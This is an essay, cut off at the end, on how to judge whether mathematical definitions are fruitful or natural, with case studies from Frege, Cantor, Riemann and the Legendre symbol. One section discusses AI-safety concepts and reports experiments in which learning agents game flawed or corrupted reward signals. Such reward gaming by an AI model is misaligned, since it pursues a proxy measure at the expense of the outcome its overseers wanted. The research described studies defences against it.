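# Fruitfulness and Naturalness of Mathematical Definitions as Measures of Theoretical Progress

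## Why do definitions matter for judging progress in mathematics?

A mathematical definition fixes the meaning of a word or symbol using others that the reader already understands. Definitions, axioms and proofs together make up the written body of a mathematical theory. Landsman's *Rigour from rules* gives two rules that can be read back into Aristotle and that journals still impose: an author must deduce every new proposition from earlier ones and define every new notion through earlier ones. Deduction and definition must both start somewhere, so a theory also has unproved axioms and primitive notions that are not defined through earlier ones.

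Mathematicians talk as if a definition can be good or bad in ways that go beyond obeying these rules. They speak of the "right", "proper" or "natural" definition of something and make finding it a goal of research. Tappenden observes in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* that they may count finding it as a significant advance in knowledge. The standard account of definitions seems to leave no room for such an advance, so it is not obvious what the advance could consist in.

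### The puzzle

A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a new expression by declaration, with no commitment to any earlier use of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", an invented word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Once someone has defined the word this way, "raimexes are rational" is certain without observing any raimexes.

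The most common form is the explicit definition, which equates a new expression with a combination of old ones. In a language that already has 1 and the plus sign, "2 = 1 + 1" can be an explicit definition of 2. It can also be a theorem, if 2 was introduced in another way. Sereni (2024) stresses in *Definitions and Mathematical Knowledge* that nothing in the form of the formula distinguishes the two. The difference lies in what the author is using the formula to do. Whitehead and Russell, who set out in *Principia Mathematica* to derive mathematics from logic, called a definition "the expression of a volition, not a proposition", and so neither true nor false.

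Logicians put two conditions on a stipulative definition. The first is eliminability, which means that the defining expression can always replace the defined term. More exactly, every formula containing the new term must be provably equivalent to a formula of the old language. The second is conservativeness, which means that any formula of the old language that can be proved with the definition can also be proved without it.

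Suppose we define "x is G" in ordinary arithmetic to mean that x is greater than 3 and less than 10. We can then rewrite every statement about G as a statement about 3, 10 and the order of the numbers, so the definition lets us prove nothing new about numbers. But suppose we define "x is G" to mean that x is greater than y and less than 10, without specifying y. Then 5 is G if we take y to be 1 but not if we take y to be 7. This introduces a contradiction into arithmetic, so the stipulation is not a legitimate definition.

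On one account, a legitimate definition adds nothing to what a theory can prove. A reader could replace every defined term in a textbook with the longer expression it stands for and lose no theorem. Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, concluded, "No definition extends our knowledge." Whitehead and Russell wrote that "theoretically, all definitions are superfluous", but kept them because the formulae would otherwise soon grow too long to manage.

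Tappenden quotes Harris's retrospective of twentieth-century algebraic geometry (the study of shapes given by polynomial equations), which holds that the definitions reflect the field's progress as much as the theorems do. He also quotes Spivak's undergraduate textbook on Stokes' theorem, which relates the behaviour of a quantity throughout a region to its behaviour on the region's boundary. The simplest case is the school calculus rule that the integral of a quantity's rate of change over an interval equals the difference between its values at the two ends. Spivak writes that the general theorem is trivial because its terms "have been properly defined", and that it has significant consequences. The work put into the definitions made the proof short.

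Harris has new expressions in mind, while Spivak seems to mean better definitions for old ones. The word "prime" shows how an old expression can come to have a better definition. At school, a prime is defined as a number other than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Another definition says that a prime is a number p, other than 1, such that whenever p divides a product bc, it divides b or c. Among the positive whole numbers, the two definitions pick out the same numbers.

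The two definitions of "prime" differ in the system of numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. There 6 equals (1 − √−5)(1 + √−5), and 2 divides 6 but neither of these factors. So 2 is prime in the school sense, because it has only trivial factorizations, but not in the other sense, which requires a prime that divides a product to divide one of its factors. Algebraic number theorists use "prime" for the second property and "irreducible" for the first, since the most significant facts about primes turned out to depend on the second. The school definition had not led anyone to say anything false, yet it is hard to deny that mathematicians learned something by changing it.

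The two sides may not contradict each other. Eliminability concerns what one could prove in principle, with unlimited paper, and the advance might lie elsewhere. As Sereni notes, Whitehead and Russell themselves conceded that a collection of definitions reflects a choice of subjects and a judgement of what is most important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and denies that most stipulative definitions are abbreviations, since the definition of G above adds a meaningful predicate to the language and no rule requires the new expression to be shorter than the old one. Landsman describes definitions as conventions that are neither necessary nor arbitrary. If they are not arbitrary, there should be reasons for preferring one to another.

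### Four tests

Four tests come up again and again when people argue that a definition is a good one.

Unification means bringing results or cases that mathematicians had handled separately under one statement or one pattern of proof. A definition unifies well if the cases turn out to have something in common besides the name it gives them.

Later use of a definition is work that relies on it after its introduction, especially work by other people for other purposes. These people have no stake in the definition, so their continued use of it is some evidence that it helps them reach results they care about.

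An explanatory proof shows both that a theorem holds and why. A definition passes the test of explanation if it makes such a proof possible for a theorem that earlier arguments had proved but not explained.

Independent rediscovery happens when people reach the same definition, or a provably equivalent one, without taking it from one another. A definition found this way is less likely to be a quirk of its first author.

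The tests are not independent. Tappenden finds judgements of fruitfulness and explanation hard to separate, because mathematicians often count a consequence as significant when it helps to answer a "why?" question. Frege, who belonged to the tradition that produced the puzzle, insisted that definitions create nothing, but he also wanted them to be fruitful. Imre Lakatos, the philosopher who did most to bring the history of proofs into the discussion, described mathematicians as revising definitions in response to proofs and counterexamples.

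In an empirical science, much of that pressure comes from observation, because a theory built on the wrong quantities eventually makes some predictions that fail. Tappenden borrows an example from Hilary Putnam. In the nineteenth century, a physicist could hold that kinetic energy is, by definition, half the mass times the square of the speed, but physicists gave up that formula after relativity.

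In pure mathematics, no experiment can show that a definition was a poor choice. Suppose we call a positive whole number "splendid" if it is 7 or a multiple of 12. We can prove that the product of two splendid numbers is splendid unless both are 7. This theorem is correct but worthless, and its proof doesn't justify the definition, because checking a proof settles only whether the conclusion follows. Without data, mathematicians have to rely mostly on something like the four tests to decide whether a definition was worth making.

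### Programs, oracles and probabilities

The theory of ideal agents is in roughly this position. It studies reasoners and decision-makers with idealised powers, such as unlimited time to think, and draws on two bodies of standard mathematics.

The first is computability. A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows step by step, and a Turing machine is the usual mathematical model of a machine that runs a program with as much time and memory as it needs. A function is computable if some program returns its exact value for every input. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) also describe weaker grades in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. In one, a program can approximate the function's value to any precision chosen in advance. A function is merely limit-computable if a program's outputs converge to the right value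 but there is no known point at which they are close to it.

The halting problem illustrates the difference. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But it is easy to write a program that answers "no" at first, runs the program in question, and changes its answer to "yes" if that program stops. Its final answer is always right, but a user who sees "no" can't tell whether that answer is final.

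An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult to get instant answers to questions of some fixed kind, including questions that no program could answer. A halting oracle, for instance, determines whether any given program will eventually stop, which Turing proved no program can do in every case. Nobody can build one, but theorists use oracles to study what would follow if we could answer a certain kind of question.

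The second body of mathematics is probability. A probability distribution gives each possibility in a list a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Sampling from the distribution means picking a possibility at random with those chances. A Bayesian prior is the probability distribution that a reasoner holds over hypotheses before seeing the evidence. The reasoner then uses Bayes' theorem to revise it as evidence arrives.

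This works well for a coin that has landed out of sight but badly for mathematics, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains. One example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, and the laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. So a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything.

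### Three definitions with little or no data

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical inductors to address the problem of how to hold beliefs about unproved mathematical statements. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices for mathematical sentences that no efficient trader can exploit for unlimited profit at bounded risk. The prices serve as probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents the definition to mathematicians as one answer to the problem.

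We can learn almost nothing about the definition of a logical inductor from experiments. An algorithm that meets the definition exists, but its inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and its good properties hold only in the limit or after a delay for which they have poor bounds. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so no finite record of prices, however foolish, could show that a sequence isn't a logical inductor.

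A reflective oracle is a randomising oracle that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can query that same oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced it because ordinary programs cannot fully predict one another. If two players each try to work out the other's move by running the other's program, both programs run for ever.

A reflective oracle cannot be tested in a laboratory, so the case for the concept rests on proofs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a recent theory of agents that predict each other, credits earlier work with the two main results, that reflective oracles exist and that some of them are limit-computable. The second result means that a program could approximate such an oracle, but a bad answer from the program would not settle anything, because one could always reply that it had not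 yet run for long enough.

A quantilizer is a decision rule that samples from the best fraction q of a trusted base distribution of actions instead of taking the best action. It is meant to address the worry that a machine that picks the highest-scoring action on an imperfect measure may pick one that does harm. Jessica Taylor devised it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the mathematics of AI safety. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), suggests one possible base: the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them.

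In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) put learning programs in a small grid. One tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, while up to four others displayed their true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard learning method, got stuck on the false tile. After a million steps, a quantilising program had collected about as much displayed reward as Q-learning and far more real reward, though its results varied much more.

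*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tests quantilizers on three harder simulated tasks: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In each task, a program trained to maximise a flawed score did well by that score but badly by the real goal. The hopping robot, for example, was rewarded for leaning forward, and it did so and fell over. Quantilizers beat these maximisers on all three tasks. They improved substantially on plain imitation of the human demonstrations only for the robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

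These figures do not test the definition itself. Carey points out that the programs had only a sample of human play to learn from, not the base distribution, and that a trained network only approximates the rule. Taylor's theorem gives a guarantee for only one of the three tasks, pinball, and there the quantilizers did worse than imitation. That result does not contradict the theorem, but it is modest evidence against the hope that a program which roughly follows the definition will have the benefits the theorem guarantees for one that follows it exactly.

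## What makes a definition fruitful?

Mathematicians call a definition fruitful when it contributes to significant results. But if every defined term can be replaced by its definition, it is hard to say what a definition could contribute. Frege faced this difficulty in his own work and, on one reading, changed his mind about it.

### Frege's missing links

Frege wanted to show that arithmetic is part of logic, so he needed to define number in purely logical terms. In section 70 of *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (*Grundlagen*, 1884), he wrote that we should reject a definition as "completely worthless" if we could omit it without leaving a gap in any proof.

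Taken literally, the condition that a proof must need the definition rules out every eliminable definition, since a proof can always do without one. On a weaker reading, a definition passes if we need it to prove some sentence that contains the defined term, but then almost every definition passes. For example, nobody can prove that a product of splendid numbers is splendid without knowing what "splendid" means. The condition therefore seems either to contradict eliminability or to be trivial, a puzzle that Boddy (2021) sets out in *Frege on the Fruitfulness of Definitions*.

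Boddy's solution is to read Frege as giving definitions two roles. One is to explain a concept already in use. The other is to introduce a sign that serves merely as an abbreviation within a system of proofs. A fruitful definition plays both roles, which it can do only if someone uses it to prove sentences containing the defined term.

Frege defined the number of Fs as, roughly, the collection of all concepts whose instances we can pair off one-to-one with the Fs. The number of houses on a street with eleven houses is then the collection of all concepts with eleven instances. Few people would recognise this as what they meant by "eleven". We could instead define the number of Fs as the Moon, whatever F may be. This definition is eliminable and conservative, so it is a legitimate stipulation, but it makes two and three the same number. Frege's definition is better because the familiar laws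 of arithmetic are supposed to follow from it. As Boddy argues in *Frege's unification*, proofs of those laws would show that the laws need no content beyond what the definition supplies.

A definition can fail this test, and in a sense Frege's did, because Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system in which Frege had carried out the proofs. But the test works best for a word already in use, since a new expression has no familiar laws to recover.

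Schirn, in *Frege on the Purpose and Fruitfulness of Definitions*, finds in the early Frege the bolder thesis that what we infer from a fruitful definition can extend our knowledge. Around 1880 Frege complained that logicians who followed George Boole formed new concepts only by joining old ones with "and" or "or", which is like marking out a new region on a map using only lines already drawn there. He preferred to start from a whole statement, such as "12 is a multiple of 4". If we treat the 12 as replaceable, we get the concept of a multiple of 4, and if we treat the 4 as replaceable, we get the concept of a factor of 12. With "every", "not" and "if", Frege could also define limits and continuity, whose boundaries don't follow existing lines. He wrote that the consequences of such definitions lie in them as plants do in seeds, not as beams do in a house, and he held that we need these definitions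 for proofs without gaps.

By 1903 Frege was writing that a definition only packs a complex content into a short sign, and that one which tries to save us a proof is "logical sleight of hand". Schirn traces this change to the theory of definition Frege had developed in the meantime. Replacing a defined sign with its definition changes the sentence but not the thought it expresses, and Frege held that we prove thoughts. So any thought we can prove with the definition can also be proved without it. In 1914 Frege granted that analyzing a familiar concept may lead to a new proof, but he denied that the analysis is a definition. He considered it an axiom because it asserts that two expressions already have the same sense.

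Boddy does not accept that Frege dropped the requirement. In the same 1914 text, Frege compares idle definitions to stucco ornament on a building, and Boddy reads this as restating the requirement. Both readings may be partly right. A definition used in the working proofs is not ornamental, even if a logician could remove it. But Frege's mature theory gives him no logical reason to prefer one removable definition to another. He granted only that definitions have great psychological importance.

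### Counting theorems

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of logic and science, came closer to giving a measure of fruitfulness. He was describing explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for theoretical purposes. He called the new concept fruitful if it is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements", which are laws in an empirical science and theorems in logic. One of his examples was temperature, which occurs in many important laws, such as the one that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas.

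The problem is the word "many". As Tappenden points out, any theorem has infinitely many consequences, most of them as trivial as the step from A to "A and A". A worthless definition therefore has as many consequences as a good one. For instance, for every positive whole number k, it is true that k times any splendid number other than 7 is splendid. This gives infinitely many true universal statements, none of them useful.

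Counting also fails in astronomy. Astronomers worked from a list of nine planets until the discovery of Eris, a distant body much like Pluto, left them unsure what belonged on the list. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU) considered two definitions of "planet". The first requires a body to orbit the Sun and be large enough for its own gravity to have made it round. The second also requires the body to have cleared its neighbourhood of debris. Pluto and Eris meet the first definition but not the second, which the IAU adopted.

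Whatever is true of all planets in the wider sense is also true of all planets in the narrower sense, because the narrower class lies inside the wider one. So the narrower definition yields at least as many truths of the form "all planets are such-and-such". By the same reasoning, a definition that admitted only Jupiter would yield at least as many as the narrower one.

A better argument for the IAU's choice uses a ratio proposed by the astronomer Steven Soter: the mass of a body divided by the combined mass of everything else in its neighbourhood. The ratio is above 5,000 for each of the eight planets from Mercury to Neptune, but only 0.33 for the largest asteroid, 0.1 for Eris and 0.07 for Pluto. The gap reflects how the solar system formed. A few bodies swept up or scattered the material around them, while others stopped at an earlier stage. The second definition draws its line at this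 gap, whereas the first puts Pluto in the same class as Neptune.

Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, replaced Carnap's count with the idea that a fruitful concept helps to answer significant questions. One can also measure fruitfulness by how well a definition serves the goals of whoever is redefining the term. The IAU, for example, wanted a classification that reflected current knowledge of the solar system. This measure fits the IAU's case well, but it makes a definition only as good as the goal it serves. A philosopher who still hoped to reduce all of science to statements about sense impressions might find a definition of "object" that is fruitful for that purpose, though most colleagues would think the purpose a dead end. Both measures therefore depend on which questions and goals are significant, and the people who introduce a definition are not the best judges of that.

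### Theorems that do not mention the term

A formal test might avoid the need for such judgements. Malliaris and Peretz (2021), in *Realizing Infinity*, call a definition "somewhat useful" if it is an integral part of a correct proof of some theorem. It is "actually useful" if the theorem does not include the definition in its assumptions or its result. The second condition excludes definitions that only help prove theorems about themselves.

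Their test case is Georg Cantor's definition of infinite sizes. Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members one-to-one, and a set is countable if we can pair its members with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Cantor used this to prove something about ordinary numbers. A number is algebraic if it solves a polynomial equation with rational coefficients, as √2 solves x² − 2 = 0, and transcendental if it solves no such equation. The proof runs as follows:

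1. A finite list of fractions determines each polynomial, and there are only countably many such lists.
2. Each polynomial equation has finitely many solutions, so there are only countably many algebraic numbers.
3. The real numbers are not countable, so some of them are not algebraic.

The conclusion that transcendental numbers exist does not mention infinite sizes, so Cantor's definition is actually useful.

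Joseph Liouville constructed transcendental numbers thirty years before Cantor's proof that they exist, without any theory of infinite sizes, so Malliaris and Peretz are wrong to describe the existence of these numbers as an open question that Cantor settled. This error doesn't undermine their test, because the test requires a definition to be integral to only one proof of the theorem, not to all of them. But the test then depends on what "integral" means.

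We can state the theorem about splendid numbers without the word "splendid": if two numbers are each either 7 or a multiple of 12, and they are not both 7, their product is a multiple of 12. A proof of this could still introduce the word in its second line and drop it before the last. If that were enough to make a definition integral to a proof, every definition would be actually useful. If "integral" meant that no proof could do without the definition, no eliminable definition would be actually useful. The word must therefore mean something between appearing in a proof and being indispensable to it.

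A definition might be called integral to a proof if the proof becomes unmanageably long without it. In a chain of twenty definitions that each use the previous term twice, writing out the twentieth term in full takes 2²⁰ copies of the original term, which is more than a million. Avoiding this length is useful, and it is the reason Whitehead and Russell kept definitions. But any shorthand for a long expression saves space, and the Legendre symbol, which lets us state several cases of a theorem about primes in one line, looks at first like mere shorthand. The saving also depends on what else is in the language, since an equivalent definition may shorten the proof just as much.

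Alternatively, a definition might be integral if people could not find or follow the proof without it. This fits the view in Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) that we ultimately want understanding from mathematics, not just true statements. Tappenden's *Proof Style and Understanding in Mathematics I* adds that a fruitful formulation may be indispensable in practice, because there may be no proofs available without it. An eliminable definition can be indispensable in this sense if nobody would have found the proof in its expanded form.

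One objection is that intelligibility is a fact about human minds, which is roughly what Frege meant by "psychological". Tappenden concedes this for some cases. Mathematicians use a small diagram to remember how to multiply octonions, an eight-dimensional kind of number, and the diagram may be only a memory aid, since it has no systematic connection with anything else. He also concedes that beings with different brains might find other formulations fruitful. But judgements of simplicity in physics also depend on human minds, and an account of scientific method can hardly leave them out. This reply seems right, though it means that "integral" will never be as exact as the rest of the proposed test.

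A definition can also help people find theorems without appearing in the proofs. Malliaris and Peretz give an example from model theory, the branch of logic that studies which structures satisfy which axioms. Saharon Shelah defined stable theories by counting certain descriptions of elements in infinite structures, and found that the infinite structures of these theories contain large, highly uniform sets. Malliaris and Shelah (2014) then looked for something similar in finite graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Every graph of n points contains a set of roughly log n points that are either all joined to one another or all unjoined. They proved that graphs without a certain lopsided pattern contain a much larger set of this kind, of size n to some fixed power. The infinite theory guided them to this theorem but need not appear in its proof, so the formal test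 could miss one of the best uses of the definition of stability.

Malliaris and Peretz warn against using their test to dismiss definitions, because a definition may need centuries to show its use. Their example is the square root of −1, which took a very long time to become useful. Passing the test can therefore count in favour of a definition, but not having passed it yet is only weak evidence against it.

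### Riemann and Weierstrass

If a definition's value may become clear only much later, then calling it fruitful today is a forecast. Tappenden's *History of mathematics illuminates philosophy of mathematics* (2024) treats fruitfulness as a prediction, usually tacit, that an approach will lead to further discoveries. It may take decades to learn whether an approach is a method that works in other cases or a trick that works in only one. Tappenden's example is a long disagreement over complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. These are numbers of the form x + iy, where i is the square root of −1, and each can be pictured as a point in a plane.

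In his 1851 thesis, Bernhard Riemann defined functions of x + iy by a condition on rates of change. A quantity w is a function of x + iy if its rate of change in the y direction is i times its rate of change in the x direction. The square of x + iy meets this condition, but x − iy does not. The definition requires no formula for w. Karl Weierstrass instead began with power series, which are infinite sums of the form a₀ + a₁z + a₂z² + …. Expanding a series again around other points can often extend the function beyond its original region.

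As Riemann knew, any function meeting his condition has a power series around each ordinary point, so the two definitions largely cover the same functions. The two sides disagreed about where to start. As Tappenden describes it, Weierstrass's side looked for explicit representations of functions and ways to compute their values, while Riemann's side described functions by their general properties and proved that they exist without necessarily producing a formula.

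Riemann also had a new idea for functions with more than one value. Every number except 0 has two square roots. If we start at 1 with the root 1 and walk once around 0, letting the root change smoothly, we return to 1 with the root −1. Riemann replaced the plane with two sheets, connected so that one trip around 0 leads from the first sheet to the second and another trip leads back. On this surface, now called a Riemann surface, the square root has a single value at each point.

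Both men were working on a problem that Carl Jacobi had posed in 1832. The simplest related case is familiar from calculus. The integral of 1/√(1 − t²) from 0 to x gives the angle u whose sine is x. It is easier to reverse this and study x as a function of u, since the sine has one value for each u and repeats at regular intervals. With a polynomial of degree three or four under the root, the same reversal gives the elliptic functions. With higher degrees it gives functions that repeat at arbitrarily small intervals, which Jacobi called "unreasonable". He proposed instead to reverse p sums of integrals together. By 1851 two mathematicians had each solved the case p = 2, but their calculations were so heavy that there was little hope of extending them to larger p.

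Bottazzini gives the rest of the story in *"Algebraic Truths" vs "Geometric Fantasies"*. In 1854 Weierstrass, then an unknown schoolteacher, solved the problem for every p, but only for integrals that involve no root other than the square root of a polynomial. He published a fuller version in 1856 and promised a continuation. In 1857 Riemann used his surfaces to solve the problem for the integrals of algebraic functions in general, almost in passing, and treated Weierstrass's result as a special case. Weierstrass withdrew the continuation. He believed his own methods would lead to the same results, but at the end of 1869 he still had not overcome the "algebraic difficulties". The solution he then thought he had found contained errors, which he later acknowledged.

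On this evidence Riemann's prediction did better, but Weierstrass had a serious objection. Riemann's proof that the functions he needed exist relied on Dirichlet's principle, the assumption that a certain integral has a smallest value which some function attains. Weierstrass produced a counter-example to it. In 1864 he told the Italian mathematician Felice Casorati that Riemann's surfaces were "geometric fantasies". David Hilbert gave the principle a rigorous justification only around 1900, so for several decades Riemann's approach led to discoveries while an important part of its justification was missing.

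Weierstrass planned to build a rigorous theory of functions of one variable and then of several, and to base his treatment of the functions from Jacobi's problem on it. He succeeded for one variable. For example, he found a way to write any function whose power series converges everywhere as a product of factors. This result grew out of his work on the harder problem. He never reached a satisfactory theory for several variables. Bottazzini finds the two approaches still in conflict in the early twentieth century, and both have influenced the subject since.

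The prediction account explains why an early verdict could be wrong and why people could give reasons for changing it. It has two weaknesses. First, it sets no deadline for the discoveries, so a defender can always ask for more time. Second, the prediction is about a whole approach. Riemann's success came from combining his condition on rates of change, his surfaces and a doubtful principle, and we cannot tell from the history how to divide the credit among them.

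### Whose use, and for what?

Riemann devised his surfaces to deal with functions that have several values, so their success at this is weak evidence that the definition is fruitful. His solution of Jacobi's problem is better evidence, because someone else had posed the problem long before and others had failed to solve it in general. Even this evidence is limited, because Riemann knew what he wanted from his own definitions and understood them better than anyone else.

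Use by others does not depend on the inventor's skill in this way. Neuenschwander's *Documenting Riemann's Impact on the Theory of Complex Functions* reports an earlier survey of about ten journals that found more than 500 publications referring to Riemann in the 25 years after his death in 1866. The figure covers all of his work, including his geometry, and not every reference is a use. It matters more who took up the function theory. In Germany, Riemann's students promoted it, but so did many mathematicians he had not taught. In Italy, Enrico Betti translated the thesis as early as 1859.

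French mathematicians were slower to adopt Riemann's ideas. In their 1875 textbook, Charles Briot and Jean-Claude Bouquet praised his results but saw no advantage for their own purposes in surfaces with many sheets, since Augustin-Louis Cauchy's older method was adequate for them. After 1880 a younger generation, including Henri Poincaré and Émile Picard, read Riemann's followers and then Riemann himself. Neuenschwander finds numerous quotations from Riemann's writings in their publications. Their adoption of his ideas is good evidence of fruitfulness, because they had a respectable French alternative and no loyalty to Riemann.

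It also matters whether anyone expected the use. An author can shape a definition to fit results they have in mind, but not results that nobody has thought of. Richard Dedekind developed his concept of an ideal, a special kind of collection of numbers, for the arithmetic of algebraic numbers. In 1882 he and Heinrich Weber used it to rebuild the theory of algebraic functions, which Riemann's followers had regarded as geometry. According to Tappenden, mathematicians stopped seeing Riemann surfaces as a handy way to picture functions and accepted them as the proper setting for the theory because of unexpected success of this kind. Hermann Weyl, who wrote a classic book on Riemann surfaces, called them the "native land" of the functions.

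Even an inventor's own use of a definition can be good evidence if the result surprises the inventor. According to Bottazzini, Weierstrass once believed that one could extend a power series to any point of the plane along a path that avoided the exceptional points. While looking for a proof, he discovered that this is false. For example, the series 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + … converges inside the circle of radius 1 but has no extension across any point of that circle. Weierstrass could not have chosen his definition to reach this result, because he had been trying to prove the opposite.

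## When does a definition unify or explain, and when does it only abbreviate?

Good definitions often shorten what mathematicians write, but so do many useless ones. Tappenden argues that the Legendre symbol, notation that Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced for a law about prime numbers, is a real advance even though it looks like an abbreviation.

### A law about pairs of primes

For two different odd primes p and q, p is a square modulo q if some square number leaves the same remainder as p when divided by q. According to the law of quadratic reciprocity, p is a square modulo q exactly when q is a square modulo p, unless both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. In that case, exactly one of them is a square modulo the other.

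With 5 and 11, both answers are yes. The square 16 leaves remainder 5 on division by 11, and 11 leaves remainder 1 on division by 5, as 1² does. With 3 and 7, the answers should differ because both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, and they do differ. The prime 7 is a square modulo 3 because it leaves remainder 1, but 3 is not a square modulo 7 because squares leave only the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 4 on division by 7.

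Normally, knowing a number's remainder on division by one prime doesn't help us work out its remainder on division by another. An odd number, for instance, can leave remainder 0, 1 or 2 on division by 3. Several of the number theorists whom D'Alessandro quotes in *Proving Quadratic Reciprocity* see no obvious reason why the two questions about p and q should be connected. Carl Friedrich Gauss first proved the law of quadratic reciprocity in 1796 and later found seven more proofs. A 2019 count found 246. One proof is enough to establish a theorem, so presumably many of the mathematicians who found later proofs were looking for something else, such as the reason the law holds.

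Gauss's first proof of quadratic reciprocity gives little sense of why the law holds. He checked the law for 3 and 5, assumed that it held for all primes below some prime T, and showed that it could not then fail at T. A failure could take eight forms, and he had to rule out each one separately. The number theorist Henry Smith called the proof "very repulsive to any but the most laborious students".

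### The symbol and the case against it

The Legendre symbol, written (n/p) here, is not a fraction. For a whole number n and an odd prime p, it has one of three values:

- 1 if n is a square modulo p and not a multiple of p
- −1 if n is not a square modulo p
- 0 if n is a multiple of p

The law of quadratic reciprocity then fits on one line:

(p/q) × (q/p) = (−1)^((p − 1)(q − 1)/4)

The exponent is odd exactly when both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4. For 5 and 11, the exponent is 10, so the product is 1 and the two symbols agree. For 3 and 7, the exponent is 3, so the product is −1 and they differ. In the 1850s, Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slight generalisation of the symbol to rewrite Gauss's first proof, which reduced its eight cases to two.

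A sceptic can reply that the cases are still there. Three are in the definition of the symbol, and the exception for remainder 3 is in the exponent, so replacing the symbol with its definition brings them all back. We could produce a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn in the same way, by defining a predicate that is true of anything that is a milkshake or Saturn and stating everything in terms of it. Tappenden, who uses this comparison, grants that the symbol looks at first like an obvious gerrymander, a category drawn around unrelated things for convenience.

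We can't answer this objection by appealing to brevity, because we can make the law even shorter. We could define R(p, q) to be 1 if p and q obey the law and 0 otherwise, so that the whole law becomes R(p, q) = 1. This holds without exception, but we can't prove it or use it without going back to the definition of R. If the Legendre symbol were like R, it would only shorten the statement of the law.

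### What the symbol does outside the law

Tappenden replies that mathematicians study the function the symbol denotes in its own right, and that it has properties the definition doesn't state. It is multiplicative, meaning that (mn/p) = (m/p) × (n/p). So if neither m nor n is a square modulo p, their product is a square modulo p. For example, 3 and 5 are not squares modulo 7, but their product 15 is, because it leaves remainder 1, which is 1².

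The quickest proof, which Berger (2024) gives in *Three proofs of quadratic reciprocity and their impact on twentieth century mathematics*, uses Euler's criterion. If n is not a multiple of p, then n raised to the power (p − 1)/2 leaves the same remainder as (n/p) on division by p. Since (mn)ᵏ = mᵏnᵏ for any power k, it follows that (mn/p) = (m/p)(n/p).

The function is also periodic, since adding p to n does not change (n/p). With these two properties and the law, we can find out whether 15 is a square modulo 61 without trying any squares:

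1. Since 15 = 3 × 5, (15/61) = (3/61) × (5/61).
2. Since 61 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, the law lets us swap the numbers in each symbol, which gives (61/3) × (61/5).
3. Since 61 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3 and by 5, this equals (1/3) × (1/5), which is 1.

So 15 is a square modulo 61, and indeed 25² = 625 = 10 × 61 + 15. We could not have done anything like this with R.

In algebra, the symbol is a group homomorphism, which is a map from one group to another that preserves the operation. A group is a collection with an operation, such as multiplication, that we can always undo without leaving the collection. The numbers from 1 to p − 1 form a group if we multiply them and keep only the remainder on division by p, and the numbers 1 and −1 form a group under ordinary multiplication.

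Only two homomorphisms exist from the multiplicative group of nonzero residues modulo an odd prime p to the group {1, −1}. One sends every element to 1, and the other is the Legendre symbol. For numbers that are not multiples of p, we could therefore define the symbol as the only homomorphism that takes both values, without listing cases or mentioning squares. The list of cases is a feature of one way of writing the definition, not of the function. No one has a comparable alternative description for the category "milkshake or Saturn".

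Tappenden's main evidence comes from later work. Gauss and his successors looked for similar laws about cubes, fourth powers and higher powers. For fourth powers, Gauss had to extend the whole numbers to numbers of the form a + bi. David Hilbert included finding the most general law of this kind in his list of central problems, and Emil Artin's reciprocity law solved it. Artin's law uses a function called the Artin symbol, which includes the Legendre symbol as a special case.

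To see how, let q* be q if q leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and −q if it leaves remainder 3. If we add √q* to the rational numbers, along with everything we can then get by arithmetic, the enlarged system has two symmetries, meaning rearrangements that preserve sums and products. One leaves every number alone, and the other exchanges √q* with −√q*. For an odd prime p other than q, the Artin symbol is the symmetry that has the same effect as raising numbers to the power p, if we ignore multiples of p. Raising √q* to the power p gives √q* times (q*) to the power (p − 1)/2. By Euler's criterion, that last factor equals the Legendre symbol (q*/p), again ignoring multiples of p. The Artin symbol is therefore the symmetry that leaves every number alone if (q*/p) is 1, and the one that exchanges √q* with −√q* if (q*/p) is −1.

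The same q* removes the exception from quadratic reciprocity. D'Alessandro notes that mathematicians often state the law as (q*/p) = (p/q). If q is 3 and p is 7, then q* is −3, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 and so is a square modulo 7. Since 7 is also a square modulo 3, the two sides now agree. The exception for remainder 3 came from using q where −q was needed.

This argument has a gap. Any function is a special case of countless more general ones, most of them worthless, as Tappenden concedes. The Artin symbol counts in favour of the Legendre symbol only if it is a good generalisation. The evidence for this is strong. Artin's law covers squares, cubes and higher powers together, and work on these laws has connected arithmetic with fields as distant as complex analysis and the division of a circle into equal parts. Legendre also could not have planned for this later use.

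But this is evidence for the function more than for Legendre's definition of it. Tappenden himself holds that once we explain quadratic reciprocity through Artin's law, the "real definition" of the Legendre symbol is the one that presents it as a case of the Artin symbol. A definition can start as an abbreviation and later turn out to have named something that unifies.

### Counting patterns of argument

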